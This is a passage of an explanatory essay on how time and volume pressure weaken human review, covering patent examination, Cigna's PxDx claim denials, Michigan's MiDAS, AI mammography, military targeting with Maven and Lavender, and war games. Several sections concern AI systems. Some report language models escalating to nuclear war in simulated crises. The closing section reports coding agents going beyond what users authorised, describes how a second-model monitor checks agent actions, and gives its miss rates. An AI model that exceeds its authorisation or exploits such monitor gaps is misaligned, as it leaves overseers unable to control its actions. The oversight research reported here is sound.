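Pay and performance ratings can increase this pressure. GAO held focus groups with nearly 50 patent examiners, who described bonuses for output but none for quality. One said examiners could survive mistakes, but "if you don't meet [output] you are gone from the job".

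The office's quality score was a weak check on errors. Supervisors reviewed only about 6% of an examiner's decisions and did not have to choose them at random. The office calculated the error rate by dividing the number of reviews that found a clear error by the number of decisions the examiner had issued, including unreviewed ones. An examiner with a clear error in every reviewed decision would therefore have an error rate of only about 6% and could still pass.

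Applicants can take advantage of the time limits too. Some examiners told GAO that applicants file very broad claims and rewrite them after the first rejection, when the examiner gets far less time. One examiner had four hours to assess what was essentially a new application. USPTO officials explained the rewriting differently, saying that applicants invest more in their claims once they know an invention has commercial value.

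### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna handled this step. Its PxDx system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment appropriate. If it isn't, the system sends the claim to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

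Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica attributes the average to company documents but does not publish the calculation behind it. When doctors sign in batches, the average indicates the total time they spent, not how long anyone considered a particular claim. Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

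Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop patients from getting care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

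Without PxDx, Cigna would probably have paid many of these claims automatically. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim was cheaper than reviewing it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying without review, and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, but PxDx made denials almost free, so the default changed from paying these claims to denying them.

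A fast denial can still be correct. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, said its purpose was to identify unnecessary or even harmful care. If the list is sound, it may be right to deny most mismatched claims. The review times show that doctors added little to the software's assessment, but not how often that assessment was wrong.

### The lawsuits since 2023

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In their part of a later *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they alleged that its doctors denied claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna denied this, and in its formal answer (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the patients' legal claims but let others proceed, including unfair competition and breach of the duty to act in members' interests, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna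 use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim PxDx had denied their treatment. A patient often cannot tell from a denial letter whether a system like PxDx was involved.

Another plaintiff withdrew under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, leaving two. The parties were still gathering evidence, according to a further stipulation dated 24 August. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The court had not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

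UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The suit could involve thousands of people in 21 states, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023). UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions.

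The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the length the software predicted. A target like this restricts reviewers more directly than a time quota, because they miss it if they disagree with the software. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the lawsuit has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to turn over internal information.

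### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. When MiDAS found a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent them a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. According to the complaint that a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system automatically found fraud if no answer arrived within ten days. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and seize wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

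The agency later re-examined its findings. Robert Charette gives the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in *IEEE Spectrum*.

| How the agency found fraud | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These rates mean about 44,000 findings were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented many mistakes, but the agency did not choose at random which cases its staff handled, so those cases may have differed from the start. Even with human involvement, almost half the findings were wrong. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment in which participants were less likely to correct a recommendation when its error was large.

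People accused of fraud through MiDAS had to prove their innocence in practice, although the agency would normally have to prove the fraud. Some learned of the accusation only when Michigan took their money. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

### When the patient has to ask for a review

When a company or agency saves time on the first decision, the people affected may have to appeal to get a real review, an example of what Susser calls displacement. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor decided it had been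 necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, the other 95% of denials stand without being reconsidered, whether or not they were right.

A low number of successful appeals may mean that the decisions were good or that people did not challenge bad ones. Suppose two insurers each deny 100,000 claims, only wrongly denied patients appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The insurer with fewer successful appeals may have wrongly denied fewer claims, or a smaller share of its wrongly denied patients may have appealed.

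| | Careful insurer | Careless insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of wrongly denied patients who appeal | 100% | 5% |
| Appeals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Denials overturned | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong denials that stand | 0 | 38,000 |

The two insurers have identical appeal records, so an auditor could tell them apart only by examining denials that nobody appealed. In a random sample of 500 such denials, she would find no mistakes at the careful insurer and about 194 at the careless one.

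A high success rate on appeal can overstate how many denials were wrong. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in 2025 that patients or their doctors had appealed 11.7% of private Medicare Advantage plans' 2023 denials of requests to approve care in advance. The plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials, or just under 10% of all denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some succeed because they send missing paperwork.

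The lawsuit against UnitedHealth raises the same problem. Its widely repeated "90% error rate" is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. A 90% reversal rate would be a serious failure among appealed cases, but it doesn't establish the error rate for patients who didn't appeal.

### Fewer readings without worse screening

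A hospital can reduce its breast-screening workload without asking radiologists to read faster. The Swedish trial MASAI cut reading workload by 44%. Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to a second radiologist (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*).

| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
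|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for tests, interim analysis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives, interim analysis | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the interim figures from *Augmentation or erosion?*. The panel also summarises the trial's final results. AI-supported screening detected a share of cancers 6.7 percentage points higher than standard reading did, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The rate of cancers between screenings was lower with AI support, which was enough to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

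The trial does not prove that one reading is as good as two in general. The software also advised the radiologists as they read, which may account for some of the additional cancers they found. The trial measured reading workload, so a hospital would still have to subtract the cost of the software from its savings.

A software update can change who gets a second reading even if the rule stays the same. In a study of past Norwegian mammograms, the older version of one system gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would cut the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist from 12.9% to 6.5%. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

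### When nobody knows the right answer

Unlike mistakes in insurance claims, missed breast cancers usually come to light whether or not the patient complains, but it is often unclear whether the radiologist made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women whose cancers appeared between screenings. The radiologists found no sign of cancer in 82 cases. In a similar review of 46 cancers, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classified only 17% of the earlier results as clearly wrong. They saw slight signs in another 41%, but half of these were too unspecific to point clearly to cancer.

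Courts find about 40% of the patents in lawsuits invalid, according to one estimate that GAO cites. But few patents reach court, and those that do are unusual. The USPTO notes that companies accused of infringement often pay for a licence when a patent is strong and challenge it in court when it is weak.

The office's quality reviewers check a random sample of decisions, which avoids this bias. In fiscal year 2023, they found that between 92% and 98% of the decisions met each of the four main legal requirements, but only 84% met all four. This figure still depends on the reviewers' judgment, and it leaves out errors where both the examiner and the reviewer failed to find an earlier invention.

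Michigan learned how often its fraud findings were wrong only by examining them again. An office could learn its error rate much sooner by regularly giving a random sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed, to reviewers who have enough time and don't know the original decision.

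## Armed conflict: war games and accounts of fast targeting

Auditors and courts can examine the records of insurers and patent offices, but armed forces keep most of theirs secret. Outsiders therefore rely on two weaker kinds of evidence: war games, which show how people or AI models behave in an imaginary crisis, and accounts of real operations from officers, journalists and monitoring groups.

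### A conflict at machine speed

The research organisation RAND ran a war game for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and everyone has AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if decisions happen that fast.

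RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems in the game led to unintended escalation. Wong recalls that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Her team had speculated that robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring, but the fighting went on to kill people in the scenario, which sharply raised the tension.

Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. A threat is easier to believe if the side making it cannot back down at the last moment. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a thought experiment by Horowitz in which President Kennedy enforces the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a system programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to cross. Kennedy would hand over the decision to convince the Soviet leaders that he was serious, not to gain speed, since ships are slow enough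 for a president to decide about each one. He would have to trust the machine to interpret an ambiguous incident as he would.

### Experts who kept a person in charge

The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has run war games in which players are asked directly how much a machine should decide. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan. The American crews have too much to do and their defences react too slowly, so the scenario combines volume pressure with deadline pressure.

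Each team advises the president on how to use a new AI system that can run the ships' defences. The team can recommend letting the AI choose targets and fire, letting it choose targets while a person fires, or leaving both to people. According to the briefing, full autonomy makes the defences 25–30% more effective because they can engage targets faster.

The researchers told some teams that the AI assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time and others that it did so 95–99% of the time. They also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither difference detectably affected the teams' choices. This is surprising, because a system that misjudges 15 to 30 threats in 100 needs a supervisor far more than one that misjudges one to five. The experts may have cared more about who should be responsible for killing than about accuracy. The study may also have had too few teams to detect an effect,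 with only about 24 at each level of accuracy.

Keating joined a Hoover war game in autumn 2025, playing one of China's military leaders. The AI had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group required a person to give the final order to fire, and kept that rule however dangerous the crisis became. The script then had the system malfunction and kill American soldiers despite the rule. In the game that Lamparth and colleagues describe, the president likewise uses the AI whatever the team recommends, and it fires on the Chinese boats. These games show what experts prefer, but not whether human approval would have prevented the accident.

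### AI leaders facing a deadline

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 simulate the teams. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI choose targets and leave the firing to a person. None of the models' choices changed significantly when the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, so the models were poor substitutes for human players.

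*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Twelve games had a deadline and the other nine were open-ended. Payne scored each action on a scale where 125 means nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 the threat of a strategic nuclear strike and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was around 850 in both. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline.

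These deadlines limited how many moves the models had before a defeat became final, not how long they could think about each move. A side that is about to lose has little reason not to gamble on its last turn. Payne also cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, whose other features may explain part of the change. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a random accident built into the game escalated a choice that was already extreme.

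In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players to simulate a border crisis between two nuclear powers. They concluded that the source of AI escalation is still unknown.

### What a few games can establish

According to *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, claims that AI causes escalation rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games. CSIS researchers therefore ran an experiment in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They randomly divided the players into two groups that faced the same crisis with a nuclear rival, but only one group knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The groups' initial responses did not differ significantly, and over 60% of the players in each combined several approaches, such as diplomacy and economic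 pressure.

This does not contradict RAND's result, because CSIS varied what people knew about a rival's AI, while in RAND's game the machines could act before people did. The CSIS experiment also had only about 15 players per group, so it would probably have missed a difference even if 60% of one group and 40% of the other had favoured a particular response.

RAND's evidence is weak because a single game that escalates cannot show whether most such crises would escalate or only one in ten. The designers also choose the scenario, the players and the rules for how the machines respond, and the players know that nobody will die. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that when a game is played only once or twice, much of its value lies in how the players reach their decisions. RAND's game was useful in this way because it showed that people might use autonomy settings as threats.

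### From detection to strike order

Real targeting now depends heavily on Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system works, drawing partly on public demonstrations.

| Step | Who does it |
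|---|---|
| Combine drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map | Software |
| Mark possible targets with a yellow box | Software |
| Check whether the marks are correct | Analyst |
| Select a target | Person |
| Rank the available weapons and aircraft, for example by time to strike, distance and fuel | Software |
| Choose one and order the strike | Person |
| Watch the result through the sensors | Person |

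This is prior approval, but the software has already selected what the person looks at and ranked her options by the time she orders the strike.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows how much can depend on the first detection. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's AI detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle and the commander made the final decision, but the detection did not show who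 was inside.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS attributes the comparison to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Exercises are easier than war, and neither account gives the share of targets each team got wrong.

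Much of the work that disappeared was probably clerical. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, as saying that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If this was true of the 2,000 people in 2003, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. Even if Maven removed all the clerical work, 20 people could match that only if the software also did some of the analysis.

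Cukor's percentages are only a rough estimate, but they illustrate how far targeting can speed up before it reduces the time for judgment. Suppose a job took 100 minutes, including three minutes of analysis. CSIS reports that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast, which would cut the job to ten minutes without shortening the analysis. An anonymous official says language models made it another five times as fast. If the two gains multiply, the whole job takes two minutes, less than the analysis alone originally took. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without making judgment worse, but doesn't test this claim.

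### One target every 86 seconds

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

> 86,400 seconds in a day / 1,000 targets = about 86 seconds per target

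Over the 38 days, the average was about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Neither number measures how long anyone spent reviewing a target. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target on the first day.

Planners could also have prepared many of the targets before the war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour planning cycle for air operations, so an aircraft that followed this cycle on the first day would have carried out a plan made before the war. To measure review time, an investigator would need to know when each reviewer opened a target's file, what she examined and when she approved the strike.

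### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most widely quoted figure for review time comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had been directly involved in using AI to choose targets. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the military knew from checking a sample that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

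If all these figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that a target is male would reveal a mistake only if the system had marked a woman. An officer who checked nothing else would still approve an attack on a civilian man whom the system had mistaken for a militant because of his name or phone.

Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each. Many of these reviews could have waited, because no one has to decide within seconds whether a person belongs to an armed group. The officers' accounts therefore suggest that the pressure came from the number of targets and the pace their superiors set. In *The Guardian*'s report of the same testimony, one officer described constant demands for more targets.

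The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Six anonymous witnesses cannot establish an average for a whole army, and outsiders cannot question them. But they said they had done the work they described, and their accounts broadly agree. The denial mainly describes what the rules required, and officers under pressure may not have followed those rules. The 20-second figure is therefore best treated as credible testimony about how some officers worked.

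### Giving the order and checking the target

On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

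Both statements can be true, because Cooper's is about who gives the order and the witnesses' warning is about how much that person can verify first. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer who wrote the Washington Institute's analysis, supports the use of AI but argues that analysts must know when to question its recommendations. That requires time and often information from outside the system, such as a recent report on who uses a building.

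Some information can be sent quickly without this kind of review. Brennan cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. It makes sense to send these warnings immediately, because a late warning may get a pilot killed, while a false one may send her on an unnecessary detour. The same argument does not apply to choosing targets.

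### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Keating puts the death toll at 175 or more.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed.

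The cause of the mistake is less certain. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

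If outdated intelligence was the cause, the military had about ten years to correct it. A few more minutes before the launch would have helped only if somebody had used them to look at a recent image or ask who used the building. The pace of the campaign could still have mattered, because a team with hundreds of targets has less time to recheck old entries. The public evidence does not show whether this happened.

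### More strikes in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI changes how often civilians die. In November 2026, Shabibi published an analysis with Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's AI arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

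| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average death toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

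Other changes in the same period make it impossible to say how much of this was due to AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required commanders there to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Software that finds more targets and rules that make approval easier would both increase the number of strikes.

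Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It may still have done so, because the looser rules might have caused even more deaths without it. Palantir told Shabibi and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. A fair test would compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

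In 2024, a US official said that Maven had helped identify targets for a group of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

### Does faster striking bring success?

Cooper says that the United States achieved its military objectives in Iran in less than 40 days. The number of targets alone cannot confirm this, because it measures how much the military attacked, not what the attacks accomplished. A longer list may also contain less important targets. If strikes on the 200 most important targets do most of the damage to an enemy, strikes on another 800 found the same day add less than the first 200 did, but each one still carries a risk to civilians.

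Winning quickly can also create new dangers. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told Keating that if AI helped the United States win quickly in a war over Taiwan, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons immediately.

### When a weapon may fire without asking

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise that judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon.

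The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent, so time pressure can also reduce the scrutiny a weapon receives before use.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from the reviews, provided they operate under human supervision, attack equipment rather than people, and protect places such as crewed ships and bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks". This wording covers both deadline and volume pressure. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away. The missile would arrive in 100 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in about 33 seconds at 900 metres a second. If ten of the faster missiles arrived together, an operator who had to approve each response would have about three seconds per missile.

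Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and Aegis have had automatic firing modes since the 1980s, but operators must activate them. The case for using these modes is strong only if the sensors can reliably tell missiles from other objects, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

Maven does not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target and orders the strike. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, Maven would also fall outside a treaty that governments discussed at the United Nations in November 2026, since the UN definition covers only a single system that both selects and strikes the target. Rules like these restrict weapons that act without approval, but they do not set a minimum time for a person to consider a strike before approving it.

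A dispute over Claude raised the question of who may set such limits. CSIS reports that in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of the model and dropped earlier restrictions, including one on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. US policy permits some autonomous weapons, so a supplier's contract could have been stricter than the government's rules.

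### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

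The American commitment is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the president. A leader can make the final decision and still depend on software that has classified a radar signal as an attack. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls the agreement between the two presidents only a starting point and discusses how AI is beginning to enter early warning and command systems. Better analysis could help leaders recognise a false alarm sooner, but it could also make a wrong warning harder to question. Petrov questioned the 1983 alarm partly because he did not fully trust the new satellite system.

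Neither promise guarantees a leader enough time. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear policy researcher, described to Keating a conventional war in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a long-range non-nuclear missile. The launch fails, and an AI battle management system assigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. China's leaders would then have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the incoming missile was nuclear, even though no machine had decided to use a nuclear weapon and the submarine may be the most efficient way to destroy the target.

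## AI agents: records of how people approve their work

Armed forces rarely disclose how long an officer looked at a target before approving a strike, but companies that sell AI agents can count every request for approval and every answer. In 2026 Anthropic published figures from millions of interactions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files and send messages. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software development accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's public interface. Most of the evidence concerns that work, and most of it comes from a company that sells the agents. Outsiders cannot check the underlying records.

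### From a request to a finished change

Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. If a developer asks it to fix a fault that stops customers logging in, the agent might read the login code, edit a file, run the tests and try a different edit if one fails. The software around the model turns the model's output into actions and can pause for a person's approval. At the end, the agent submits a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the company's shared code.

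The developer can take part at several points. A permission prompt requires her prior approval for a single action, such as running a command. If she watches the agent work, she can interrupt it, which is a veto. Code review is prior approval of the finished change, but it comes too late to prevent anything the agent did along the way, such as deleting a database. Someone can also read the agent's logs afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also treats auditing, live monitoring and steering as separate practices.

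Limits set in advance can cover the whole process. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing down a "behavioral envelope" that specifies what the agents in an application may do and where they must pause for a person. Separate software enforces the envelope, so the application does not rely on the agents to limit themselves.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It used a model to read the transcripts and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, so a developer who had to approve every action would give about ten approvals per instruction.

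### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. They gave the same commands to auto mode, a system in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. The figures in the table are calculated from the published totals.

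| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 89.6%, so asking a person about every command would have added almost nothing to the automatic check.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulated reviewer started at 100% and never fell below 20%. The testers' drop may overstate the effect of fatigue, because those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

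The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not destroy anything they owned. Developers protecting their own company's data might read more closely. However, real users have been removing the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through.

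Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for a whole task but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan concerns what users want, which they know better than the agent does, and they see far fewer plans than permission requests. Plans may also contain more to disagree with, so the difference does not prove that users examined them more carefully.

### From approving to interrupting

In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one instruction.

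Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. The Decoder is more skeptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often than less experienced ones (about one turn in 11, compared with one in 20). The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that many of these users were following the work. But the records don't show whether a developer was watching during an uninterrupted turn.

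The comparison may also reflect who becomes an experienced user. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the product several times a day and may have trusted it more from the start.

People were less involved in harder work. On the public interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

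### What replaced the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, since developers can review those edits later. Other actions go to the second model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. This prevents a persuasive but false justification from influencing the check. If the check blocks an action, the agent must look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops and asks the user, or ends the session if the agent is running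 unattended.

Under manual approval, an agent waits indefinitely if the developer has left her desk. In auto mode, it continues unless the second model blocks it, so that model usually makes the final decision on each risky action.

The check works in two stages, because a single quick one would interrupt too much. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%. A slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that the system missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

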